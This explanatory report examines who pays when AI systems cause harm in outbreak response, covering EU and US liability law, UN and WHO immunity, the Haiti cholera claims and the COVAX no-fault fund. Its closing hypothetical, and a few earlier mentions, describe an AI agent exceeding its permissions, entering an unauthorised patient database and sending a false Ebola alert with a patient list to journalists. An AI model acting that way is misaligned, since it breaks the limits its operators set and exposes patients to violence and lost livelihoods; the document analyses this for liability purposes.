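The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI companies and, under some conditions, presume that the fault caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. That might have helped the trader in a country such as France, where courts are more willing than English ones to compensate purely financial loss.

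The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025, having concluded that governments were unlikely to agree. The European Parliament's internal market committee had considered the directive premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Each country's law therefore still governs claims based on fault (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

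*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act. Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. But the AI Act regulates companies and gives an injured person no right to compensation.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new act to cover testing and development. This would fill a gap in the product directive, under which a company can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was running inside OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a framework would cover the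 Medicare breach better than it would cover a lost message about cholera.

### Suing the United States

If an American agency ran the hotline, the claimants would first face sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims for injuries caused by federal employees acting within the scope of their jobs (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Act has several exceptions, and the most important one here bars claims over discretionary decisions, so that judges don't second-guess policy (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

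The exception would probably defeat the trader's case. During a salmonella outbreak in 2008, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned the public about tomatoes, but investigators later traced the outbreak mainly to peppers. A South Carolina grower sued over a loss of about \$15 million. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2016 because deciding what to tell the public during an outbreak is the kind of judgment the exception protects.

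The exception doesn't protect an official who had no choice to make. In 1988 the Supreme Court allowed the family of a baby who had caught polio from an oral vaccine to sue over their allegation that regulators had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the required test data. By the same reasoning, an agency would be more exposed to liability if a binding rule required its officer to read every original message and the officer skipped one. A cautious government lawyer might therefore advise against writing such a rule, even though it would make the hotline safer.

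### When a company was following orders

An American contractor can sometimes share the government's protection from liability. The Supreme Court decided in 1988 that a manufacturer of military equipment isn't liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the manufacturer warned the government about the dangers it knew of.

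In April 2026 the Court refused, by six votes to three, to extend this protection to a contractor that had allegedly ignored the military's instructions. Winston Hencely, a soldier, was wounded in 2016 by a suicide bomber who worked for the contractor, Fluor, on a US base in Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that Hencely's suit could go ahead because the military hadn't authorised the poor supervision he alleged. According to the passage that Faegre Drinker quotes, contractors ordinarily have a constitutional defence only when someone sues them "precisely for accomplishing what the Federal Government requested". The dissenting judges thought such lawsuits would interfere with the conduct of a war.

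A developer could hardly claim that it was following a government's orders if its software behaved unexpectedly, for example by texting a village when the agency had asked for drafts. That defence would be stronger if the agency had insisted on removing a safety filter and the filter's absence caused the harm. Even then it might fail, because American courts disagree about whether the 1988 rule extends beyond military equipment.

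### Does emergency immunity reach software?

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act lets the US health secretary issue declarations that protect the makers and users of emergency medical products from lawsuits. HHS (2026), the US health department, issued one in May for Andes virus, a hantavirus. It named one drug, favipiravir, and protected manufacturers, distributors, programme planners and health professionals, except in cases of wilful misconduct, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to shield drugmakers pursuing hantavirus treatments*. Another declaration covers Ebola, and HHS (2023) widened it from January 2024.

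The Act probably doesn't cover outbreak software. It covers drugs, biological products, medical devices and certain protective masks, generally once a regulator has cleared them or allowed their emergency use. Software can be a medical device, and in 2020 the FDA authorised a program that predicted which intensive-care patients were about to deteriorate. A tool that diagnosed Ebola from a patient's symptoms might qualify in the same way, but a hotline that sorts reports about whole villages looks much less like a device.

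The immunity also concerns harm from giving a product to a person, or from that person's use of it. It would be hard to apply that to a mother whose message disappeared. The Act also blocks only claims under American law, so it wouldn't stop a court in Kinshasa from hearing a case. If Congress wanted to protect surveillance software in the next emergency, it would be wiser to say so in the statute than to leave a judge to decide whether a hotline is a medical device.

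### What California's SB 813 changes

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, does much less about liability than its early drafts would have. The 2025 version would have given developers a defence against some claims if an approved private body had certified their system, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Such a defence might encourage companies to look for a lenient certifier.

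The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not include the defence. The law sets up a scheme for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, but developers do not have to use them. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court cannot find a company liable solely because it failed to meet one of these standards.

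So an audit can be evidence for either side. A clean report would be some evidence that the developer took care. If the auditor warned that the model sometimes exceeded its permissions, the report would help the mother prove that the developer should have foreseen the problem. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the California State Senate, but the state agency in charge has until January 2028 to write the criteria. These audits will therefore probably play little part in any claim from the present epidemic.

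### How contracts move the loss

A contract may determine who ends up paying, whatever a court decides. Software companies commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year, exclude liability for lost income, and disclaim any promise that the product suits the customer's purpose. Similar terms are appearing for AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

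Suppose the ministry pays \$40,000 a year for the hotline software, and a false warning forces it to spend \$500,000 on correcting the news and reopening markets. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the ministry recovers at most \$40,000, or 8% of what it spent. The mother can still sue the developer because, unlike the ministry, she didn't sign the contract and isn't bound by the cap.

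If a court orders the developer to pay her \$300,000, and the ministry has agreed to indemnify the developer against claims arising from the ministry's use of the software, the ministry has to reimburse the developer. The EU directive forbids contracts that limit what the injured person can recover, but it doesn't generally stop a customer from promising to reimburse the developer. Developers often give an indemnity of their own, but it usually covers copyright claims, which are not the main risk in running a cholera hotline.

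A ministry with some bargaining power could ask for a liability cap, in dollars, that reflects the likely harm, and refuse to indemnify the developer for actions outside the permissions they agreed on. It should also ask whether the developer has insurance that covers AI, since some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. A small ministry in the middle of an epidemic will probably have to take the standard terms.

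If the developer donates the system, a liability cap based on fees falls to zero, or to any token minimum in the contract, and the recipient may feel awkward negotiating over a gift. Donating the system doesn't remove the developer's duty of care. Someone who gives a neighbour a car knowing that its brakes are faulty can still be liable for the crash. The EU directive also covers free products that a company supplies as part of its business, and gives sponsorship campaigns as an example.

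Donors can argue for more lenient treatment because the threat of lawsuits could put them off giving. The US Congress accepted this argument for food in 1996, when it protected people who donate groceries to charities in good faith from liability, unless they are grossly negligent. But an untested hotline is harder to judge than food, which people have long experience of checking for safety, and the same protection would remove one of the donor's few financial reasons to test the hotline first.

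The open-weight model recommended earlier for privacy has a legal drawback. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is debatable whether a company's free model meets that description, especially if its licence restricts use. A firm that built a commercial hotline on top of the model would still be liable for the finished product. If a ministry's own engineers built the hotline, the ministry might keep control of the data but leave claimants without a defendant able to pay compensation.

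### Where could a person in Congo sue?

Now return the mother to Ituri. She has several possible defendants, and something stands in the way of each.

| Whom she sues | Where | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Congo's health ministry | Congo | Proving fault, then collecting from a government that was months late in paying its own Ebola workers |
| The developer | Congo | The developer probably has no property there to seize |
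| The developer | California | The judge may decide that Congo is the more suitable place |
| The US government | United States | The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising in a foreign country |
| Congo's health ministry | United States | Immunity of foreign states |
| A European supplier | EU | The supplier must have had a part in the hotline, and the court would probably apply Congolese law |

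In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the bar on foreign claims applies to any injury suffered abroad, even if the careless decision was made in the United States. So if American officials in Atlanta had chosen the hotline's settings, the mother still couldn't use the Act (the reference chapter *Federal Tort Claims Act* lists its exceptions). Suing Congo's ministry in America would fail too. US law generally lets people sue a foreign state for personal injury only if the injury happened in the United States, and, like the Act, it exempts discretionary decisions. Keitner (2025), in *Statutory Copy-Pasting and Sovereign Immunity*, argues that Congress should remove that exemption for foreign states, but this wouldn't help someone hurt in Ituri.

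Suing in California is probably her best chance of substantial compensation. People can normally sue a company where it has its headquarters, but American judges may dismiss a case if another country's courts are better suited to hear it. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, victims sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. In 1986 the judge sent the cases to India, on condition that the company accept the authority of the Indian courts.

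The mother could argue that her case differs from Bhopal because that plant stood in India, whereas a hosted model may run on American servers, and its logs and engineers are in California. The developer would answer that the village, the officer, the doctors and the alleged harm are all in Congo. It isn't obvious who would win. If the judge dismissed the case so that she could sue in Congo, and she won there, she could ask a California court to enforce the judgment. The developer could then argue that the Congolese courts hadn't given it a fair hearing.

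She would also need a lawyer willing to take one child's claim against one of the richest companies in the world for a share of the winnings. Hundreds of families with similar claims might find one more easily. Before the system goes live, a ministry could improve everybody's chances by requiring the developer to accept the authority of Congolese courts and to keep money or insurance in the country. The contract would have to give injured people the right to rely on those promises themselves.

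### Developer or deployer?

It is difficult to decide whether liability should fall on the developer that built the model or the deployer that used it, here the ministry. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed this difficulty, among others, with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, who favours new liability rules.

The best argument for holding the developer liable is that it controls the model. It can run tests that no ministry could afford, it sees failures from thousands of customers, and one repair protects all of them. The ministry can't retrain a hosted model or even stop it from changing. If the developer must pay for the harm, it has a reason to look for dangerous behaviour before release. Van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

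But unlike a charger, a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may not know that somebody is using it to read cholera reports in Swahili. A developer liable for every customer's choices would charge more or avoid risky customers. Congo would be an easy market to drop because it brings in little revenue and has a lot of disease. This argument is much weaker when the developer has offered free credits and sent two engineers to set up the hotline.

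The case for holding the ministry liable starts with its decisions to use the software for outbreak reports, what permissions to give it, and whether an officer would check the results. Only the ministry could have known that new arrivals in the camp used a different word for cholera. It could also easily have kept the software read-only. If the ministry never had to pay for the harm, it would have less reason to take precautions.

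The ministry would reply that it made these choices in an epidemic, relying mainly on the developer's claims and bound by a contract it couldn't negotiate. Telling it to supervise the software doesn't solve the problem. An AI's wrong suggestions often misled even experienced radiologists, and a district officer may have dozens of drafts to review. Any compensation would also come out of the health budget, leaving less money for other patients' care.

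Neither the developer nor the ministry should bear all the liability. If the agent gets around a technical limit that the ministry set up properly, the developer should pay, because the ministry did all that could reasonably be expected of it. If an administrator allowed the agent to send warnings and it sends a false one, the ministry should pay most of the cost. If the agent fails in Swahili, the ministry should be liable if it never tested the agent in that language, and the developer should be liable if it advertised Swahili support. Liability will be harder to assign in many real cases. For example, an update might make the model worse at Swahili the week after the ministry tested it.

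The mother shouldn't have to work out how much each defendant owes. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole amount from either one, and the two then argue about their shares. The EU directive already applies this rule to companies that are liable for the same damage. It also prevents a developer from paying her less because an officer failed to catch the error. A ministry would usually fall outside this rule, but it could count as a manufacturer if it substantially changed the product without the developer's consent and put it into service as part of a commercial activity. Letting a drafting tool send public warnings might be such a change, unless the developer had supplied the setting that allows it.

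Joint liability works best when one court has authority over both defendants. In the mother's case, an American judge could hear a claim against the developer but not the ministry. A Congolese judge could rule against both, but the mother might be able to collect only from the ministry.

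## Claims against the UN and WHO, and compensation without fault

The mother in Ituri might also want to sue WHO if its country office had recommended the developer, taken the free credits and helped to set up the hotline that lost her message. A Congolese judge would normally have to dismiss her claim without considering whether WHO had done anything wrong. WHO would otherwise look like a better defendant than a ministry that struggles to pay its own workers, because it has an office in Kinshasa and spends around $2 billion a year.

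### Immunity and the duty that comes with it

The UN's own immunity comes from the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. Section 2 protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it has expressly waived its immunity in the particular case. Section 29 requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes, such as claims over contracts or road accidents. People with such claims should therefore have somewhere to take them even when they can't sue the UN in court.

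WHO is a specialised agency, so it is part of the UN system but has its own members and budget. The United Nations convention of 1947 on these agencies gives them the same immunity as the UN in Section 4 and the same duty in Section 31. According to a United Nations report on the negotiations, the General Assembly had wanted each agency to get only the immunities its work required, with the UN's as the maximum. But Section 4 copied the UN's immunity almost word for word. Congo has accepted the annex on WHO, according to the United Nations' *Annex VII* (1948).

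WHO staff can take complaints to an administrative tribunal in Geneva, and disagreements under its supply contracts usually go to arbitration. The mother is neither an employee nor a supplier, so she would have to write to WHO and hope that it agreed to negotiate or arbitrate.

WHO has weaker protection in American courts. The United States never joined the 1947 convention and relies instead on a 1945 statute that gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that this immunity isn't absolute, because claimants can now sue foreign governments over their commercial activities. Indian fishermen and farmers had sued the World Bank's private lending arm over pollution from a power station it had financed. But in 2021 an appeals court dismissed their claim because the conduct they complained of had taken place in India. A claim about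 a hotline in Ituri would probably fail for the same reason.

### Cholera in Haiti

The duty to settle private claims did very little for the victims of cholera in Haiti, which had no record of the disease before October 2010. On 8 October, nine months after an earthquake, peacekeepers from Nepal began arriving at a UN camp near Mirebalais. They had finished their training in Kathmandu during a cholera outbreak there. About a week later, a sanitation company working for the UN came to empty the camp's waste tanks. The driver found the disposal pit full and dumped the load. Much of it ran into a stream and then into the Artibonite, a river that tens of thousands of people used for water. Philip Alston gave this account in *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2016) as a special rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the UN.

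By March 2018 Haiti had counted almost 817,000 suspected cases and 9,757 deaths, according to a United Nations (2018) progress report. The true death toll may be much higher, because many people died at home in the first months.

A UN panel of experts concluded in 2011 that human waste had contaminated the river with a South Asian strain of cholera. But the panel blamed a "confluence of circumstances", including Haiti's poor water supply, and found that no person or group was at fault. UN officials relied on that finding for years. Alston objected that the panel had offered a legal conclusion without legal analysis and hadn't considered negligence. In 2013 the same experts wrote that people at the camp were the most likely source.

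In November 2011 some 5,000 victims sent claims to the UN for compensation, an apology and investment in clean water, according to the Institute for Justice and Democracy in Haiti, which represented them (IJDH, 2020). They also asked for the standing claims commission that the UN had agreed to in its treaty with Haiti on the peacekeeping mission. The UN's chief lawyer replied 15 months later that the claims were "not receivable", because considering them would mean reviewing "political and policy matters". When the victims proposed mediation or a meeting, she refused both.

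Alston found the UN's argument that the claims were political unconvincing. The victims complained that the UN hadn't screened its troops, disposed of its sewage safely or supervised its contractor, and any company with a camp by a river has similar duties. He contrasted their claims with those from Rwanda and Srebrenica, where people accused peacekeepers of failing to protect them from massacres. Those claims raised questions of military judgement. If having to examine the UN's waste policy made a claim political, hardly any claim against the UN could succeed.

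### The lawsuit in New York

Victims sued the UN in New York in October 2013, and the court dismissed the case in January 2015. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Georges v. United Nations* on 18 August 2016.

The victims mainly argued that the UN was immune only if it offered the settlement procedure that Section 29 requires. The judges disagreed because Section 2 lists a single exception to immunity, an express waiver, and when a treaty lists one exception, courts usually assume that its drafters intended no others. The treaty also has no words such as "provided that" connecting the two sections. Finally, the judges gave weight to the US government's view, which matched theirs.

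The victims also argued that the UN had broken the convention and so couldn't claim its benefits. The court held that only a state could make that complaint, and no state had. American citizens among the victims claimed a constitutional right to go to court, but the judges thought accepting this argument would also abolish the immunity of judges and prosecutors.

The court did not have to decide whether the UN had breached Section 29, because the UN could have won even if it had.

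In a parallel case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York, *LaVenture et al v. United Nations et al*, lawyers argued instead that the UN had already waived its immunity in the 1990s by accepting responsibility for harm done by its peacekeepers. This argument also failed, because the UN can accept liability without agreeing that a court may hear the claim.

### The apology and the $400 million

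The UN changed its approach the day after the appeal ruling. By then, a draft of Alston's report had leaked to the *New York Times*. The UN's deputy head, Jan Eliasson, said the ruling was a "triggering" point that made the apology possible, according to IPS. On 1 December 2016, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the General Assembly that the UN was "profoundly sorry for our role" (quoted in Atlanta Black Star). Ban accepted moral responsibility, but the UN never accepted legal responsibility.

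Ban also presented a plan costing about $400 million over two years and asked governments for the money. The text that the United Nations published has him calling it the assistance "requested", though people often describe it as a promise. Brian Concannon, the victims' lawyer, told VOA that half would fight cholera and that the other half was, at one point, meant for victims and their communities.

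By the end of 2025 donors had paid $21.9 million into the trust fund for the plan, about 5.5% of the $400 million. The fund had 56 cents left, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). The US aid agency gave $10 million. Belize, Grenada and Palau gave $79 each, probably their shares of unspent peacekeeping money that the UN had invited its members to redirect.

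The trust fund was only one channel for cholera funding. The United Nations put total international spending on cholera in Haiti at more than $680 million by 2018. But that total includes spending since 2010, so much of the money came before the plan. It also paid for treatment and clean water, which Haitians would have needed regardless of who had brought the disease.

The UN considered paying a fixed sum to each family bereaved by cholera in Haiti. The United Nations' *A new approach to cholera in Haiti* (2016) explains that this would be difficult because death records were incomplete and some patients had given false names to avoid the stigma of the disease. The trust fund's money went instead to community projects such as water systems, latrines and equipment for clinics. These had helped over 50,000 people by the end of 2023, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *UN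 Haiti Cholera Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund 2023 Annual Report* (2024). The two agencies running the projects received $12.3 million in all. Divided among the bereaved families, that would have been about $1,260 for each recorded death.

### The case for immunity and the case against it

Almost everybody in this dispute, including Alston, wants the UN to keep its immunity. The best reason is that immunity protects it from hostile national courts, and this applies even more strongly to WHO. WHO's Director-General can declare an international emergency over the objections of the affected state, whose government may be furious at losing flights and tourists. Without immunity, a judge who owed his job to that government could order WHO to withdraw the warning, or could freeze the bank account that pays for its vaccinators. WHO works in nearly 200 legal systems, and hostile courts in a few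 of them would be enough to make it cautious.

Money is another reason. The Haitian claimants asked for $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. Alston applied these amounts to everyone infected by mid-2016 and got almost $40 billion, nearly five times the annual budget for all UN peacekeeping. An organisation facing claims that large might stay out of the countries that most need it. WHO's emergency fund was nearly empty after its first payment for Ebola in May 2026, and it couldn't have paid even a modest judgment.

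The strongest objection is that victims end up with no remedy, and that the UN decides whether they deserve one. Its own lawyers ruled that the Haitian claims weren't private, and nobody outside the UN could overrule them. Yet the UN had told the International Court of Justice in 1998 that its immunity "does not leave a plaintiff without remedy", because a claimant could always use another means of settlement. In *Jistis ak Reparasyon pou Tout Viktim Kolera MINUSTAH* (2015), Rosa Freedman and Nicolas Lemay-Hebert argue that the duty to offer such a procedure counterbalances immunity, and that the UN kept its immunity without fulfilling that duty.

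The case for immunity supports keeping claims away from hostile judges, but it is a poor reason to deny claimants any hearing. An arbitrator in a neutral country couldn't freeze WHO's accounts in the middle of an epidemic. Capping compensation would also keep the cost manageable. The General Assembly already limits compensation for harm by peacekeepers to $50,000 a person and ties it to local standards. At the full cap, the 9,145 deaths recorded by mid-2016 would have cost $457 million, a large sum but far less than $40 billion. The UN has also paid lump sums before. In 1965 it settled with Belgium over harm its forces had done to Belgians in Congo, and it kept its immunity. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016), by a lawyer who thought the New York ruling was correct, similarly argues that the UN, with its immunity safe, ought to offer the victims some procedure.

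European courts may eventually push WHO in this direction. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights held that judges deciding whether to respect an organisation's immunity should consider whether claimants have another reasonable way to pursue their claim. In 2013 it declined to apply this test to claims against the UN over Srebrenica, partly because the Security Council had authorised that mission, whereas a WHO software project has no such authorisation.

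### Whose mistake was it?

Even if WHO agreed to arbitrate, the arbitrator would have to decide whose mistake it was, which is hard when WHO chose the software, a ministry runs it and a company hosts it. In 2011, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on the responsibility of international organisations. They aren't a treaty, but courts and governments often use them as a guide.

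Under Article 6, WHO is responsible for what its agents do while performing its functions. An "agent" here is a person or entity, such as a company, that the organisation has charged with carrying out or helping to carry out one of its functions, not an AI agent. Adappt.ai, the vendor taking over the operation of EIOS, could well qualify, because scanning for outbreaks is WHO's job. A developer that only sells access to a model probably wouldn't.

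The ministry's officers normally act for Congo. If the ministry lends an officer to WHO but keeps some authority over her, Article 7 attributes her conduct to WHO only if WHO had "effective control" over it. An arbitrator would care more about who told her to approve the alert that night than about whose name was on the project.

The law does not so far treat software as a person or an entity, so its actions must be attributed to the people who set it up and ran it. If WHO staff gave an AI agent access to the laboratory database and were supposed to be monitoring it, an arbitrator would probably treat what it did there as WHO's conduct. If a ministry administrator later changed the setting without telling WHO staff, the conduct seems more attributable to Congo.

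WHO couldn't escape responsibility just because the behaviour was unexpected. Article 8 covers agents who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they are acting officially and within the organisation's overall functions. The article was written with people in mind, but it would be strange if WHO were responsible for a clerk who disobeyed instructions but not for software that departed from its instructions while doing the same job.

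WHO and the ministry can also both be responsible for the same act. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three Muslim men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent away from their base at Srebrenica. The troops were serving under the UN, and the judges accepted that the UN might be responsible as well. The relatives could sue the Dutch state even though the UN was immune. Shared responsibility may help victims mainly because one of the parties has no immunity.

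The 2011 articles deal with breaches of international law, so they don't give the mother a claim in an ordinary court. They could be more useful to Congo. If an AI agent run by WHO sent Congo's confidential notification to neighbouring countries too early, Congo could argue that WHO had broken Article 11 of the International Health Regulations.

### How the COVAX fund worked

No-fault compensation avoids most of these arguments, because a fund pays injured people without requiring proof of who was to blame. In 2021 WHO and the insurer Chubb set up such a fund for COVAX, the international scheme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries. It covered people in 92 low- and middle-income economies, but only for doses supplied through COVAX, not for doses of the same vaccine that their governments had bought directly.

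The fund paid for deaths and for serious injuries that led to hospital treatment and permanent impairment, but not for minor effects such as a sore arm or a week off work. Applying was free. Applicants sent medical evidence to a claims company owned by Chubb, whose reviewers judged whether the vaccine had probably caused the injury. Applicants could appeal a rejection.

Payments followed a formula:

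$$\text{payment} = 12 \times \text{GDP per person} \times \text{severity factor}$$

In a country with a GDP of $650 per person, a family would therefore receive about $7,800 for a case with a severity factor of 1. Donors financed the fund in advance through a levy of ten cents on each dose, so a billion doses would raise $100 million. In Haiti, by contrast, the UN asked governments for money after the harm had occurred, when they had little to gain from giving it.

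People who accepted a payment gave up their right to sue over the injury. This mattered a great deal to the manufacturers, which had also insisted that governments indemnify them before any doses were shipped. COVAX had set aside doses for people in humanitarian emergencies whom government campaigns would miss, such as refugees in areas under rebel control. Several manufacturers wanted the aid groups giving those doses to accept the legal risk, and most of the groups couldn't afford to. AI developers might well ask aid groups to accept the legal risk of using their systems.

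No-fault funds can also pay few of the claims they receive. By mid-2025, the US fund for injuries from emergency medical products had received more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims and had paid a few dozen.

WHO raises no-fault compensation funds as an option for governments in its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which are general-purpose AI models that handle text, images and other data. It also raises the option of rules that would make it easier to prove a case in court. A no-fault fund could compensate patients who never find out which company or hospital was responsible for a model's mistake. But the guidance is mainly about health care, where the victim usually has a doctor and a medical record, and it doesn't set out how a fund should be designed.

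### Why AI harm is harder to insure

A vaccine fund depends on recorded facts. The applicant has a card showing the date and batch of the dose, doctors know roughly which injuries to expect and how soon they appear, and a medical reviewer can compare the two. The mother whose message disappeared and whose child died has no evidence that the software ever read the message. Cholera would have been killing children in her village even without a hotline, so the death itself isn't evidence that the software contributed to it.

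The ministry's log could provide some of the evidence that the vaccination card provides, because a reviewer could look up her message in it. The reviewer would still have to decide whether prompt help would have saved the child. A fund could follow the French courts and pay for the lost chance of survival, though valuing that chance would involve a good deal of guesswork.

False alarms pose the opposite problem, because the victims are easy to find and there are far too many of them. Suppose a false report leads to a quarantine that keeps 60,000 people from work for ten days, and each normally earns $3 a day. They lose

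$$60{,}000 \times \$3 \times 10 = \$1.8 \text{ million}$$

If the hotline paid a levy of ten cents on each message, as COVAX did on each dose, 300 messages a day would raise $10,950 a year. At that rate, the fund would take 164 years to cover a single quarantine.

Pooling many hotlines helps. If each had a 1% chance of causing such a quarantine each year, its expected cost would be $18,000 a year, or about 16 cents a message, which is affordable. A hundred hotlines paying that amount would bring in $1.8 million a year, enough to cover one false quarantine. But unlike vaccine injuries, which mostly happen independently, false alarms could happen together, because the hotlines may all run on the same model. If a faulty update led ten of them to cause false quarantines in the same week, the fund would owe ten years' income at once. It would need large reserves or a government guarantee.

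A fund for false alarms would need different rules from COVAX, which paid for bodily injury, because the most common harm from a false alarm is lost income. If laboratories later found no outbreak, the fund could pay everyone inside the quarantined area a flat sum per day, perhaps by mobile phone. People would only have to prove where they lived. Singapore paid a similar allowance to self-employed people under quarantine during the 2003 SARS outbreak. The payments might also make people more willing to obey a quarantine.

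Supporters of ordinary lawsuits fairly object that if a fund pays the victims and they sign away their claims, a careless developer loses nothing beyond its levy. The fund could instead take over the claims and sue the developer itself, which would also mean that each family would not have to find a lawyer in California.

### A false Ebola alarm

In a hypothetical case, WHO supplies an AI agent to Congo's health ministry, under a joint programme, for a district on the Ugandan border. The agent is allowed to read alerts and draft reports for the duty officer. A company in California hosts the model, and WHO pays for the hosting. One night the agent counts several rumours about the same family as 14 separate cases of Ebola. To confirm them, it gets into a patient database it has no permission to use. It then sends a warning to 300 addresses, including those of some journalists, with a list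 of 90 patients attached.

By morning the list is on social media, and the governor quarantines the district. The first tests are negative, but officials remember that the first tests in Bunia missed the real outbreak, so they keep the quarantine for ten days until better tests come back. Uganda closes the border for three weeks, although nobody has Ebola.

The table gives the likely outcome for four of the victims.

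| Victim | Claim against the developer | Claim against the ministry | Claim against WHO | Fund with COVAX's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher on the list, whose neighbours burn down her house | Good, if a court will hear it | Good, but slow to collect | Immune; she can ask for a settlement | Nothing, as she has no bodily injury |
| The family of a woman who dies in labour at a roadblock | Weak | Good | Immune; a settlement is unlikely | Probably nothing |
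| A labourer who loses $30 in wages | Not worth bringing | Weak | Immune | Nothing |
| A Ugandan fish trader who loses three weeks' income | Weak | Weak in Congo, and barred by immunity in Uganda | Immune | Nothing |

The teacher is in the best position. The agent broke into a database that the ministry had protected badly, and the agent's developer should have tried to prevent the break-in. The developer and the ministry could both blame the neighbours for the attack, since courts are often reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. But Ebola patients have faced fear and violence before, so an attack on somebody named as a patient is foreseeable. If the California court refuses to hear her case, she can sue the ministry in Congo, which has had a data protection law since 2023, though she would have to wait for the ministry to pay.

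Her claim also tests WHO's duty to settle private disputes. Any hospital or company might lose a patient list, so WHO would find it hard to call her claim political. Alston made the same argument about the sewage in Haiti. Even if WHO settled, it might not bear the cost, because its standard agreements with host countries commonly require the government to deal with such claims and indemnify WHO, unless both agree that there was gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The money could come out of the same health budget either way.

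The woman in labour died because soldiers wouldn't let her through. The developer would argue that a governor chose the quarantine and a soldier enforced it badly, and many judges would agree that this broke the causal link between the software and her death. Her family's best claim is against the Congolese state, for running a quarantine that didn't let emergency patients out. That claim would be just as good if the alarm had been real. Deaths from quarantine enforcement are a serious risk. When Liberia sealed off the West Point district of Monrovia over Ebola in August 2014, soldiers fired on a crowd and a teenage boy died. A fund with COVAX's rules would pay only if the product had injured her, and she had never had any contact with it.

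Only the flat daily payment would help the labourer. He has lost ten days' pay, which is serious for him but much less than a case in Kinshasa would cost. Even a group claim by all 60,000 workers would be difficult, because the governor acted on a warning that looked genuine, and a quarantine isn't unlawful just because it turns out to have been unnecessary. WHO would probably argue that quarantine decisions are policy, and that argument would be stronger here than against the teacher.

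The Ugandan trader gets nothing from anyone. Her own government closed the border and could say it was protecting its people on the information it had. Congo has immunity in Ugandan courts, and a Congolese court would probably blame her losses on Uganda's decision. A fund that paid people inside the quarantined district would exclude her by a few kilometres. It could also pay border traders, but then the drivers, market porters and fish farmers who depend on them would have an equally good case, and the fund has to set a limit somewhere.

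Some of the harm would come later, to people no court or fund could identify. The next time a child in the district is feverish and bleeding, her parents may remember the teacher's house and decide not to call the hotline.
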